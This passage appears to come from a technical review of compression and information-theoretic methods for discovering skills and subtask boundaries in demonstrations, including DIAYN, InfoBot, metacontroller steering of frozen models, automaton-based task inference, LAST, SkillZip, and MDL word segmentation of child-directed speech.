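I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X | Y) is the entropy remaining in X once Y is known. If a player is equally likely to be heading for any of four objects and the first step rules out two of them, that step gives one bit of information about the goal.

For data X and a reconstruction X̃, the lowest possible rate at distortion D is

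R(D) = min I(X; X̃), over all codes with an average distortion of at most D

Minimising I(X; X̃) + β × (average distortion) for different values of β traces this curve. Larger values of β give longer, more accurate descriptions.

Someone still has to choose the distortion measure, which determines the details that the code preserves. The information bottleneck, which Tishby and colleagues proposed in 1999, replaces that measure with a second variable Y that the description should help to predict. If T is the compressed version of X, the method minimises

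I(X; T) − β · I(T; Y)

If X is a photograph of a room and Y is whether the door is open, T can leave out everything except the door.

### Skills that are easy to tell apart

*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that learns skills without demonstrations or rewards. It trains an agent so that the states S it visits reveal which skill Z is active, and maximises

I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S)

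The second term encourages random actions A. The third removes credit for skills that differ only in their actions, so the skills have to lead to different states. A network called a discriminator learns to guess the skill from the state, because calculating the exact probabilities would require summing over all states and skills.

I(S; Z) can't exceed H(Z), the entropy of the skill distribution. It reaches its maximum when the agent uses all skills equally often and no two skills share a state. With eight skills, the maximum is 3 bits. DIAYN therefore raises H(Z), while LOVE's code length penalises it. DIAYN also keeps one skill for a whole episode, so it places no boundaries.

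High mutual information doesn't guarantee useful skills either. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) shows that very different sets of skills can score equally. Two skills that stop one step to the left and right of the start have a mutual information of one bit, and so do two skills that go to opposite ends of a building. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that the reward also discourages exploration. With N equally common skills, a state earns log N if only one skill visits it and nothing if no skill has visited it. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the learned skills generally don't include every policy that would be optimal for some reward. Under certain assumptions, though, the skills' average distribution over states is the best starting point for learning when an adversary chooses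 the reward.

Two variants learn from demonstrations. Both build on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the demonstrations and the agent learns to fool it. InfoGAIL adds a latent code and maximises the mutual information between the code and the resulting performance. With one code per performance, it can separate different styles of behaviour but can't segment a demonstration. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, let the code change over time in order to learn subtask policies from unsegmented demonstrations. They maximise directed information, which counts what the recording up to each moment reveals about the current code, given the earlier codes:

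I(τ → c) = Σₜ I(τ₁…τₜ; cₜ | c₁…cₜ₋₁)

where τ is the recording and c the sequence of codes. This allows an agent to infer the current code without seeing the future.

Imitation fixes the behaviour that the codes have to explain, but the mutual information between codes and behaviour still doesn't determine the segmentation. In the key-door-gem game, each list of skill labels corresponds to exactly one demonstration, and vice versa. With eight equally common demonstrations, the mutual information is therefore 3 bits for all four decompositions in the table, including one skill per action and one skill per demonstration. A method that maximises mutual information needs another criterion to select K, D and G.

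### Boundaries where the goal starts to matter

Another approach measures how much information about its goal an agent needs at each moment. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at the end of each arm, an agent walking up the stem takes the same actions whichever goal it has. At the junction, it needs one bit to choose an arm. In the arm, it needs no further information because it only has to keep going. The junction is therefore a natural place for a boundary.

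Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010), in *What do You Want to do Today?*, introduced relevant goal information, the amount of information that an agent has to maintain about its goal. It is the smallest value of

I(G; A | W)

that still allows a given level of performance, where G is the goal, A the action and W the state of the world. Van Dijk (2013), in *Informational Constraints and Organisation of Behaviour*, calculated it for a grid of connected rooms in which any empty cell could be the goal. Identifying the goal takes 9.4 bits, but an agent that always takes a shortest route needs only 1.06 bits on average to choose its next action.

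The agent doesn't need the same information throughout the journey, however. Let E be the states and actions so far. Van Dijk measured how much new goal information the agent needs in state w, and how much of the goal information behind its earlier actions it no longer needs:

new(w) = I(G; A | E, w)

old(w) = I(G; E | A, w)

Both quantities are high around doorways. An agent crossing a room only needs to know which door to take. Once it reaches the doorway, it can discard this information, but it then needs to know where in the next room the goal is. Van Dijk also found that the agent needs new information but can't discard any at the points where routes between different doorways cross. He treats these points as a second type of subgoal. In *Grounding subgoals in information transitions* (2011), he and Polani automatically built options from the states that require new goal information.

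These subgoals come from the layout of the rooms and the set of possible goals, not from a demonstrator's plan. If every goal were in the same room, the agent would always take the same door out of the neighbouring room, and its choice of door would carry no information about the goal.

In van Dijk's experiments with information bottlenecks, the boundaries depended heavily on what the compression had to preserve. When he grouped the goals into a limited number of clusters that kept as much information as possible about the agent's actions, the clusters tended to follow the rooms. To choose the number of clusters, he divided the information they carried about the goal by its maximum, log₂ of the number of clusters. This ratio was highest when the number of clusters matched the number of rooms, in worlds with four, six and nine rooms. But each goal belonged to exactly one cluster, so the ratio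 only measures how equal the clusters are in size. In an asymmetric world with six rooms, seven clusters scored best because they split a large room in two. When van Dijk instead chose clusters that made the agent's position as informative as possible about its actions, the clusters crossed the walls and followed general directions such as north-east.

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, applied the idea to neural networks. Their agent maximises

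E[reward] − β · I(A; G | S)

Here a larger β means more compression. The second term equals the average KL divergence between the policy that knows the goal and a default policy, which averages over all goals. The agent therefore learns habits that suit many goals and departs from them only where doing so earns enough reward. Goyal and colleagues call the states where it departs decision states. They argue that these are more selective than bottleneck states, which lie on many successful routes. In their example of a T-shaped maze, every state is a bottleneck but only the junction is a decision state.

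Goyal and colleagues trained their agent in mazes with two rooms, then rewarded a new agent for visiting decision states in larger mazes. With three rooms, the new agent succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 95% for agents given a bonus for visiting rare states and 95% for agents given a bonus for making prediction errors. With five rooms, it succeeded in 85%, compared with 0% for the rare-state bonus and 54% for the prediction-error bonus. This is evidence that decision states help exploration, but they didn't compare these states with anyone's division of the task.

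This approach is also difficult to apply to demonstrations, because calculating goal information requires the goal, and a recording usually doesn't include one. Goyal and colleagues note that replacing the reward with information about the correct action would turn their objective into a true information bottleneck for imitation, but that version still needs a goal for each demonstration.

### Compressing states

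Rate-distortion theory can also be applied to learning from a demonstrator without dividing time at all. Abel's thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), develops work that he and his colleagues published in 2019. It asks how many abstract states an agent needs to make decisions similar to a demonstrator's. A function φ assigns each state s to an abstract state, and the algorithm, DIBS, minimises

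H(φ(S)) + β · E[ KL( π_E(· | s) ‖ π_φ(· | φ(s)) ) ]

The first term is the entropy of the abstract states. The second measures how far the demonstrator's action probabilities, π_E, diverge on average from those of an agent that sees only the abstract state. Abel proves that if this average divergence is at most k, the agent's expected loss of value is at most √(2k) times the largest possible value. An average divergence of 0.02 limits the loss to a fifth of that maximum.

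DIBS groups two states when the demonstrator acts similarly in both, so its groups may not match subtasks. A person walking to a door around a corner acts differently before and after the turn, so an accurate abstraction separates the two stretches even though they belong to one subtask. If the person walks east down one corridor to fetch a key and east down another to open a door, the abstraction can group the two corridors together. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) extends the approach to state-action pairs and treats state abstraction as a special case. Neither method has a variable that stays constant over a segment, so neither places boundaries in the sense that CompILE or LOVE does.

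### Steering a trained model

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, combined a rate-distortion trade-off with a variable that stays constant over a segment. They first trained a network to predict a demonstrator's next action, and also the next observation, from all observations so far. They then froze this network and trained a second one, the metacontroller, to steer it.

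The demonstrations show an agent visiting coloured cells in a set order while avoiding walls and other colours. One environment is a 7 × 7 grid with eight colours, where a program produced the demonstrations by solving for shortest paths. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called the ant moves over a 4 × 4 grid with four colours, and its controller sets the torque at eight joints. An agent trained by reinforcement learning, with an extra input that pointed along the shortest path, produced the ant demonstrations. Neither set of demonstrations contains rewards, task descriptions or subgoal labels.

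The frozen model already contained information about the subgoals. In the grid world, a linear classifier identified the current subgoal from the model's activations with about 30% accuracy in the early layers and about 50% from the middle layers onwards. Its predictions improved as the agent's route made the destination clearer.

The metacontroller changes the activations eₜ in the middle of the frozen model at each time step:

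eₜ ← eₜ + Uₜ eₜ

The matrix Uₜ comes from a short code zₜ of eight numbers. An encoder that has processed the whole recording, including the future, proposes a new code z̃ₜ at every step. It needs the future because an agent's first steps towards a red cell may look the same as its first steps towards a green one. A switch βₜ between 0 and 1 then determines whether to adopt the proposal:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

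When βₜ is near 0, the old code stays in place, and when it is near 1, a new segment begins. The switch depends only on the past, so it can also work when the future is unknown.

The metacontroller minimises

Σₜ [ −ln p(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, z₁…zₜ) + α · KL( N(μₜ, Σₜ) ‖ N(0, I) ) ]

where a is the recorded action and o the observations. This is a version of the negative ELBO with a weight α on the KL term. The first term is the distortion, or how badly the steered model predicts the actions. The KL term is the rate, where μₜ and Σₜ are the mean and covariance of the encoder's distribution for the new code and N(0, I) is a standard Gaussian prior.

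Switching tends to increase the rate, although no term penalises it directly. While the switch is closed, the model doesn't use the encoder's proposals, so they can match the prior without making the action predictions worse. When it opens, the new code replaces the old one, and the encoder has to supply information about the subgoal again, even if the subgoal hasn't changed. The objective therefore favours keeping a code for as long as it predicts the actions well.

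After training, the switch was almost always near 0 or 1, and it opened when the subgoal changed. Kobayashi and colleagues call the segmentation "essentially perfect". They illustrate this with three recordings from each environment but don't report precision or recall.

The first network learned useful representations even when some of the demonstrator's actions were random. The metacontroller, however, compressed the subgoals better when the demonstrations were cleaner, presumably because random deviations give the encoder something other than subgoals to encode. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore trained the metacontroller on grid demonstrations without random actions and on ant demonstrations that used the demonstrator's average action at each step.

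### The gap in the rate-distortion curve

Kobayashi and colleagues varied α and plotted rate against distortion. With the frozen model, the curve has a horizontal gap just below the rate at which the switches align with the subgoals. A small increase in rate across this gap greatly improves the predictions.

The gap makes the aligned solution best for a wide range of α. Suppose a controller can choose between a rate of 2 with a distortion of 10, a rate of 4 with a distortion of 4, and a rate of 10 with a distortion of 3.5. The totals, distortion plus α times rate, are 10 + 2α, 4 + 4α and 3.5 + 10α. The middle option is best for any α between about 0.08 and 3. If its distortion were 9 instead of 4, it would not be best for any α. On a smooth curve, each α selects the point where the slope is −1/α, so a small change in α gives a slightly different solution, whereas many values of α select the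 same solution at a sharp corner.

When Kobayashi and colleagues trained both networks together, the gap disappeared. For most values of α, the switch opened once at the beginning and then stayed closed, which is the degenerate decomposition with one skill per demonstration. In the grid world they trained both networks from scratch, but for the ant they started with the pretrained model and let it change. So in the ant experiment, pretraining was not enough, and the model also had to stay frozen.

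Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates internal representations that align well with the subgoals. The task lists may explain why joint training loses this alignment. Each environment has 16 training tasks, and each task is a sequence of three subgoals chosen from four. If the tasks are equally common, an ideal code can identify a whole task in 4 bits. Identifying one of four subgoals takes 2 bits, so identifying three separately takes 6. The prior on codes doesn't depend on earlier codes, so it doesn't reduce this total. One code for the whole task therefore uses fewer bits, provided the model can carry out all three subgoals from it.

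The ELBO doesn't count the length of the networks, so under joint training the model can learn to do this without penalty. A frozen model can't learn a new response to the code. It already has internal states that correspond to heading for a particular subgoal, and a fixed linear change to its activations can apparently select one of these states but not a sequence of three. The frozen model thus limits which skills are available, much as the dictionary term does in a two-part code. Compression found the subgoals here because the model being steered already represented them and training couldn't replace that representation with one that scored better on the objective.

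The evidence for the gap is narrower than the evidence that the method works. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ten metacontrollers for each α, using one randomly chosen pretrained model per environment, because curves differ between pretrained models and averaging them would hide the gap. They also decided by inspection which solutions had aligned switches.

The codes helped agents learn new tasks. In the grid world, the new task had six subgoals, and each one followed a subgoal that it had never followed in training. The agent received a reward only after completing the whole sequence. An agent that chose codes instead of individual actions reached a high success rate. Agents that used individual actions, codes from joint training or an adapted version of CompILE failed to learn the task within a million episodes.

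Kobayashi and colleagues also tested whether a code keeps its meaning in a different situation. They collected codes that were active when the ant reached a particular colour and applied them in new layouts, partway through another movement. The ant reached the chosen colour in 36% of attempts, compared with 23% without the intervention. When the intervention required a transition absent from the training data, success rose from 10% to 24%. The codes came from random sampling, which probably weakened the effect. The codes influence where the ant goes, but much less reliably than the near-perfect boundaries might suggest.

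The boundaries depend on how Kobayashi and colleagues defined a subgoal. For the ant, a subgoal is one colour. In the grid world, it is a fixed pair of colours, such as 0 followed by 1, which the demonstrator always visits in that order. The second colour is therefore predictable from the first, and a new code there would add nothing. Each grid demonstration visits six colours, so the destination changes five times, but the subgoal changes only twice. If each colour had counted as a subgoal, as it did for the ant, the same switches would have missed three of the five boundaries.

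## How much depends on the language in which behaviour is encoded?

Every method described so far requires someone to choose the basic symbols and how many bits each one takes. A theorem about programming languages limits how much these choices can matter, but the limit is useful only when there is a lot of data.

### The invariance theorem

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. This length depends on the programming language. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, states that for any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that

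|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x

A universal language can express every possible computation. For any string x, the lengths of its shortest programs in two universal languages, A and B, differ by at most a constant that depends on the languages but not on x. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, explain this constant as the length of an interpreter. Any program in A will run in B if it is preceded by an interpreter for A written in B, and the interpreter's length is the same for every program.

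Kolmogorov, whom Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, supposed that complexities measured in different reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. He therefore regarded the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* as practically unique. But the eight key-door-gem demonstrations take only 288 bits written out in full, so a difference that is negligible for a novel could exceed the whole data set. The theorem also doesn't require the constant to be small. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes an artificial language in which a string of zeros is more complex than any other string.

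Changing the language can lengthen one description by up to c bits and shorten a rival by up to c bits, so it can reverse any lead smaller than 2c. In the game, the dictionary of K, D and G was 86 bits shorter than the dictionary of half-subtasks. If c were 44 bits, about the length of six typed characters, a change of language could reverse that order.

More data settles which decomposition compresses better only if one decomposition's lead grows with the data. A decomposition that saves a few bits on every new demonstration eventually leads by more than any constant that a change of language could add. But if two decompositions describe each new demonstration in the same number of bits and differ only in the length of their dictionaries, the lead never grows, and the choice of language can decide between them however many demonstrations there are.

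No program can compute K(x) for every x, so practical methods replace universal languages with more restricted codes. Grünwald describes these as codes whose shortest descriptions an algorithm can find, though they leave some regularities uncompressed. The invariance theorem doesn't cover such codes, so the difference between the description lengths under two of them can grow without limit. He also warns that a hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, which could make the choice of hypothesis arbitrary. Rissanen's early remedy was to choose the code for hypotheses that minimises the worst-case total description length over all possible data. This code is principled but often difficult to construct, and it doesn't take into account how demonstrators plan.

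### Two subtasks with the same beginning

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup (a), grasps it (b), lifts it (c), and then puts it either on a shelf (d) or in a sink (e). The robot has eight possible actions in all, each encoded in 3 bits. The recordings contain n deliveries, some abcd and the rest abce.

If the dictionary contains the two whole deliveries, it has eight actions and takes 24 bits. Each delivery then takes 1 bit to identify, for a total of

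24 + n

If the dictionary contains abc, d and e instead, it has five actions and takes 15 bits. But each delivery now needs two labels, each chosen from three, for a total of

15 + 2n × log₂ 3 ≈ 15 + 3.17n

The split saves 9 bits on the dictionary but adds about 2.17 bits per delivery, so it gives the shorter description only for n ≤ 4 deliveries.

The second label is so expensive because the uniform code allows any entry to follow any other, including d after e. Suppose the code instead includes the rule that abc comes first and after every d or e, and that only d or e can follow abc. Then abc takes no bits, the choice between d and e takes 1 bit, and the total is

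15 + n

This is 9 bits shorter than the dictionary of whole deliveries for every n.

| Deliveries, n | Every action written out | abcd and abce | abc, d and e, any order | abc, d and e, order fixed by the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 26 | 21.3 | 17 |
| 4 | 48 | 28 | 27.7 | 19 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 30.8 | 20 |
| 20 | 240 | 44 | 78.4 | 35 |

The same twenty deliveries therefore contain either two long subtasks or three shorter ones, depending on whether the code can express which subtask follows which. If the sender must also transmit that information, using one bit for each of the nine ordered pairs of entries, the last total rises to 24 + n, the same as for the dictionary of whole deliveries.

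The methods in earlier sections differ in the same way. LOVE's penalty depends on how often each label occurs but not on which label came before it. If both destinations are equally common, the penalty assigns 1 bit to a whole delivery and 3 bits to a split one, so it favours whole deliveries for every n. The hidden Markov models in the Bayesian methods have transition probabilities and, once these are learned, can describe a split delivery almost as briefly as a whole one.

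No code can distinguish a person who chose the shelf before reaching for the cup from one who chose it while holding the cup. The same is true of the two players who differ only when the door is already open.

### Movements and goals

The cup example assumes that a recording already consists of symbols. Suppose instead that we have to choose how to encode three walks. A person carries a cup to the sink, carries another cup to the sink by a different route, and then carries a book to the shelf along the first route. A code for movements can reuse one skill for the first and third walks, whereas a code for destinations can reuse one for the two trips to the sink. If the walks are labelled in words, the amount of reuse depends on the wording, because "carry object" covers all three walks and "take cup to sink" covers only the first two.

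Each of these codes captures a real regularity, as the motion and reward models did for the walk around the swamp.

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, describe behaviour by the task it accomplishes. A task specification is a rule that determines which complete paths count as success. They represent it as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that moves from one to another as it reads symbols, and accepts the sequence if it ends in an approved state. The score of a specification φ is

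U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × h(φ)

where size(φ) is the length of the automaton's description, including its states and the transitions between them. The other term is surprise:

h(φ) = −Σᵢ ln P(ξᵢ | φ, M)

Here ξᵢ is a demonstration, M describes how the environment responds to actions, and θ is a weight, set to 1 in the experiments. With both terms in the same units, this is a two-part code in which the task takes the place of the dictionary.

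The probability comes from a model of an agent that pursues the task, succeeds with a given probability and is otherwise as random as possible. Each action has a value based on the chance of success after it, and an action whose value is higher by 2 is about 7.4 times as probable. The surprise therefore depends on the agent's alternatives, which a dictionary of action strings doesn't represent.

In Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' example, an agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid where wind sometimes pushes it downwards. It has to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and if it gets wet, it has to visit a drying tile before recharging. In one demonstration, the agent slips into water, visits a drying tile and continues. If the task were only to avoid lava and recharge, this detour would be surprising, because a shorter route was available. Adding the drying rule makes the automaton longer but the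 detour more probable.

The search starts with a candidate automaton and looks for a path that makes the demonstrations surprising. Here it finds the direct route to the recharger and labels it a failure. It then looks for small automata consistent with that label and repeats the process. It usually keeps changes that lower U but sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two experiments. In the first, the search received two complete demonstrations and could choose any automaton over the four tile colours. In the second, it received one incomplete demonstration and was restricted in advance to tasks that included avoiding lava and recharging. Both searches learned the drying rule, and the second found a probable automaton in fewer than six iterations. Both reached low scores in fewer iterations than two baselines, one of which tried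 automata in order of size.

The automata still differed from the intended task. Because of the layout and the 15-step planning limit, some differences between tasks had no effect on behaviour, and many of the resulting candidates had exactly the same score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of demonstrations. For example, if the grid contained no lava, nobody could learn from the agent's path that it avoids lava.

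The choice of symbols also introduced assumptions. Before giving example paths to the automaton learner, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues deleted blank tiles and collapsed runs of one colour into a single symbol, because one of their baselines needed it. They note that this favours automata that don't count. A task such as "stay on the drying tile for three steps" would therefore look the same as "visit the drying tile".

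### One automaton or several

In *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, Lauffer, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2022) repeated this experiment with a different language for tasks. They replaced the single automaton with several small ones, and a path counts as success only if all of them accept it. The total description length is roughly the sum of the automata's lengths, minus information they share, such as the size of the alphabet.

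This makes some tasks much shorter to describe. In another example, an agent has to observe one symbol before a second and, independently, a third before a fourth. Two small automata can check the two orders separately, while a single automaton for both needs nine states to keep track of every combination. Transitions also take more space in a large automaton. In Lauffer and colleagues' formula, each one takes

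ln |Σ| + 2 ln m

where |Σ| is the number of symbols and m the number of states. With four symbols, this is 3.6 nats if there are three states and 5.8 if there are nine.

In the grid with water and lava, the new search recovered the demonstrated task exactly, with three automata. The single automaton from the earlier work had accepted an order of visits that the task rules out. Both searches used the same demonstrations, so the improvement probably came from the encoding. The new language was also closer to the researchers' definition of the task as a set of separate rules, and the new search might do worse on a task that doesn't divide into independent rules. The algorithm also requires the number of automata as an input.

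These subtasks are also rules that apply simultaneously, rather than separate stretches of time. The agent has to dry off before recharging, for example, but it has to avoid lava throughout. A description made up of such rules can't be scored against reference boundaries, even if it matches the demonstrator's goals exactly.

### Steps named in words

Language can add information about purpose without a written task specification. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) introduced LAST, a method that merges segments from a language model into skills, in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*.

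In their experiments, GPT-4 received the goal of each demonstration and a list of its actions, such as "PickupObject Apple", but no images. It divided the list into segments of up to five actions and described each one in words. In one case, it divided 44 actions for microwaving a slice of apple into 13 segments, three of which were successive parts of walking to the microwave. A neural latent-variable model then merged some neighbouring segments and grouped segments by skill, but it could not add new boundaries.

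An MDL term encourages merging. At each step, the model has a probability q(β = 1) of starting a new segment and a probability q(k) of choosing skill k if it does. The penalty is

−Σₜ E[ log( qₜ(k) × qₜ(β = 1) + qₜ(β = 0) × 1(k = kₜ₋₁) ) ]

where the last factor is 1 if skill k was already active and 0 otherwise. Continuing the active skill is therefore cheap when the model is confident that the segment hasn't ended.

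LOVE's penalty doesn't depend on the previous skill. Fu and colleagues give an example with three skills whose probabilities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, and a 10% chance of a boundary. LOVE's penalty is 0.08 nats whichever skill came before. Fu and colleagues' penalty is 0.35 nats if the first skill came before and 0.15 if the third did, although they print the second figure as 0.20 because of a calculation error.

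The penalty still doesn't count the length of the dictionary. Fu and colleagues replace that part of the two-part code with a limit of 100 skills and later discard skills the model rarely uses. They also switch the penalty off at the start of training, partly because it can otherwise push the model towards one skill per demonstration. They report that LOVE can produce this degenerate decomposition on long tasks.

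The experiments tested LAST in two environments. BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions, and LAST learned from 100 demonstrations of each of 40 task types. ALFRED is a simulation of household tasks with more than 20,000 demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of new tasks that agents completed without further training. The ALFRED figures are for short subtasks. Behaviour cloning imitates individual actions, and LISA is a language-based method that received the same initial segments as LAST but didn't merge them as LAST does.

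| Method | BabyAI | ALFRED subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 34 | 45 |
| LISA | 36 | 46 |
| LOVE | 37 | 47 |
| LAST without the MDL term | 40 | – |
| LAST | 43 | 52 |

Removing the MDL term lowered average success on BabyAI by three percentage points. Success fell from 66% to 54% in one group of tasks but rose slightly in two of the other four groups. On full-length ALFRED tasks, where agents continued to learn from reward, LAST still solved tasks without the term but did worse than with it.

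GPT-4's segments made a larger difference there. Without them, the agent always solved the shortest of six household tasks but failed the other five. Replacing them with human-annotated segments also made the results worse. The annotators had usually divided each demonstration into four or five segments, which Fu and colleagues consider sensible for individual tasks but too long to merge into reusable skills. A division that makes sense to a person for one task can therefore be a poor starting point for compression across many tasks.

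The weight of the MDL term also affected how many skills LAST found in ALFRED. It found four or five skills with a weight of 1, nine or eleven with 0.1, and fifteen or twenty with 0.01. (The text describing these results reverses the direction, but a heavier penalty should leave fewer skills.) Success on the subtasks was highest with eleven skills, at 52%, and lowest with four, at 47%. Five skills still recurred in all three runs that Fu and colleagues examined, including one for taking objects from open receptacles. They inferred what these skills meant by looking at the segments, and they measured how useful the skills were rather than whether the boundaries matched a demonstrator's plan.

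### Identical steps under different conditions

A code can also prohibit some merges. *SkillZip* (Bai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies such a code to the written instructions that language-model agents accumulate with experience. Developers also call these documents skills, but they are texts, not units inferred from recordings. In the paper's experiments, the documents grew to about five times their original length over five rounds of revision, partly because the same rule appeared in several places.

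SkillZip looks for a library of shared rules and procedures 𝒦 and a remainder R that minimise

L(𝒦) + L(R | 𝒦)

provided that together they cover every requirement found in the original. In one example, repeated copies of a procedure take 94 tokens, while a definition, references and an exception take 32 + 17 + 3 = 52.

Judging changes by length alone would allow some harmful ones. Suppose an agent must not overwrite a file that other people are using but must overwrite a temporary copy. Replacing these rules with one general rule would shorten the document but make the agent do the wrong thing in one of the two cases. SkillZip therefore records the condition attached to each rule and doesn't merge identical-looking instructions if their conditions are incompatible. It also keeps a unique rule however rarely it applies.

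Bai and colleagues tested the compressed documents with three language models on web search, mathematics and spreadsheet tasks. The documents were 31% shorter on average and had an average score of 0.577, compared with 0.570 for the full versions, although scores fell slightly in four of the nine combinations of model and task. Documents from an earlier compressor were 9% shorter and scored 0.544. The two compressors differ in many ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about conditions.

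The guarantee also depends on a language model identifying the requirements correctly. SkillZip copies passages that it can't interpret with confidence, but a confident misreading could still remove a condition.

Applying the same constraint to demonstrations would be harder. If a player presses the same four buttons to open a locked door and to close an open one, a dictionary of actions can use one entry for both without losing anything from the action sequence. To keep them separate, the code has to include the state of the door, and someone has to decide that this part of the state matters. A written rule may state its condition, but a recording contains many facts about the state and doesn't mark which ones the player was responding to.

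## How well does compression recover boundaries that are already known?

Researchers who score a segmentation of a cooking video or a maze run have to decide for themselves where the subtasks begin. Speech is easier to score because written English already divides it into words. A researcher can delete the spaces from a transcript, have a method put them back, and compare the result with the original spacing, which nobody chose to suit the method.

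### Finding words in speech to children

Brent (1999), in *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery*, used transcripts of nine mothers talking to children aged 13 to 21 months. The transcripts spell each word as a string of phonemes (speech sounds), the same way every time it occurs. They contain 9,790 utterances and about 33,400 words, averaging 3.4 words per utterance and 2.9 phonemes per word. The method's input marks where each utterance ends but not where the words inside it end.

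Brent and Timothy Cartwright had already tried a direct MDL approach in 1996. They gave each word a binary codeword, added a list of what the codewords stood for, and looked for the segmentation with the shortest total length. Their search was so slow that they could analyse only about 170 utterances. The code also wasted bits because it fixed one assignment of codewords to words when any consistent assignment would have represented the same segmentation.

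Brent's 1999 model replaces this code with a probability for the whole transcript. It imagines that someone chose the number of different words, then their pronunciations, then how often each occurs, and finally their order. Joining the words of any candidate segmentation gives back the transcript exactly, so the candidates differ only in their prior probability, and the most probable one has the shortest description. If the word at position k is familiar and this is its f-th occurrence, it multiplies the probability by

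(f / k) × ((f − 1) / f)²

A word that occurs for the hundredth time at position 1,000 adds about 3.4 bits. A new word adds many more, since the description must also include its spelling. The model treats every order of the words as equally probable, and so treats words as independent of their neighbours.

Brent's algorithm, MBDP-1, reads one utterance at a time, finds approximately the best way to divide it into words given those it has already identified, and never revisits it. Brent wanted this restriction because people understand each utterance without waiting to hear later ones.

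*A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson, 2009) uses the same transcripts but a different prior and a more thorough search. Its first model is a Chinese restaurant process in which the customers are word occurrences and the tables are dictionary entries. This model also treats words as independent. The search, Gibbs sampling, makes 20,000 passes through the transcripts. On each pass, it goes through every possible boundary position in turn and randomly decides whether to place a boundary there, using the probability of a boundary given all the others.

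The table also includes Venkataraman's 2001 system, which reads the transcripts once, like Brent's, but scores segmentations by likelihood alone. A word counts as correct only if the system finds both of its ends and puts no boundary between them. Dictionary F1 counts each different word once, however often it occurs.

| System | Word F1 | Boundary precision | Boundary recall | Dictionary F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
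| Venkataraman, independent words | 68.9 | 80.6 | 84.8 | 52.0 |
| Brent, independent words | 68.2 | 80.3 | 84.3 | 52.4 |
| Goldwater and colleagues, independent words | 53.8 | 92.4 | 62.2 | 57.2 |
| Goldwater and colleagues, each word depends on the last | 72.3 | 90.3 | 80.8 | 59.1 |

Surprisingly, the more thorough search in the third row found fewer correct words than either one-pass system. The boundaries it placed were nearly always correct, but it missed more than a third of the true ones.

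### Why "what's that" becomes a word

Nearly 30% of the words the independent model found were two or three words joined together, such as "what's that", "do you" and "in the house". Mothers use these phrases so often that treating each one as a single word shortens the description.

"That" makes up 2.4% of the words in the transcripts but 46% of the words that follow "what's". A code based on word frequency uses 5.9 bits for "what's" and 5.4 for "that", or 11.3 bits for the phrase. If "what'sthat" is treated as a single word with 263 occurrences, it takes 7.0 bits. The merge makes the remaining uses of "what's" and "that" rarer, so each needs more bits, but the encoded transcripts still become about 920 bits shorter. Spelling out the new dictionary entry takes fewer than 50 bits.

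Goldwater and colleagues tested whether a better model of what words sound like would prevent neighboring words from being merged into phrases. They gave the model the true list of 1,321 words and made any other string extremely improbable as a dictionary entry. Word F1 rose to 68.2, but 21% of the words it found were still merged phrases, and this segmentation was more probable than the correct one. This can happen because the penalty for an improbable entry applies only when the entry first appears, while the saving recurs with every use.

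The cause is therefore the assumption that words are independent of each other. Goldwater and colleagues tested this by shuffling all the words in the transcripts and regrouping them into utterances of the original lengths, which made the words independent. Their model's word F1 rose from 53.8 to 95.6.

### A good score from a bad criterion

Brent's model makes the same assumption, but only about 6% of the words his system found were joined phrases. To find out why, Goldwater and colleagues scored several segmentations, including the correct one, under each of the three independent-word criteria. The entries below are negative log probabilities in thousands, so a smaller number means a shorter description.

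| Criterion | Correct words | Whole utterances as words | Result of the system's own search | Result of Goldwater and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venkataraman | 204.5 | 90.9 | 210.8 | 183.0 |
| Brent | 208.2 | 321.7 | 217.0 | 189.8 |
| Goldwater and colleagues | 222.4 | 393.6 | 200.6 | 200.6 |

The segmentation full of joined phrases scores 189.8 on Brent's criterion, better than the correct segmentation's 208.2. His search found neither and returned one that scores 217.0, worse than both.

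Brent's system therefore made two errors that partly cancelled out. Its criterion rewards joining common phrases, but its search missed most of these merges. A better search would have given a shorter description and probably a lower word score, close to the 53.8 that Goldwater and colleagues obtained. Venkataraman's system is a more extreme case. Likelihood alone is highest when every utterance is a single word, a degenerate decomposition that amounts to memorising the data. The system still had a word F1 of 68.9 because its search never found that solution.

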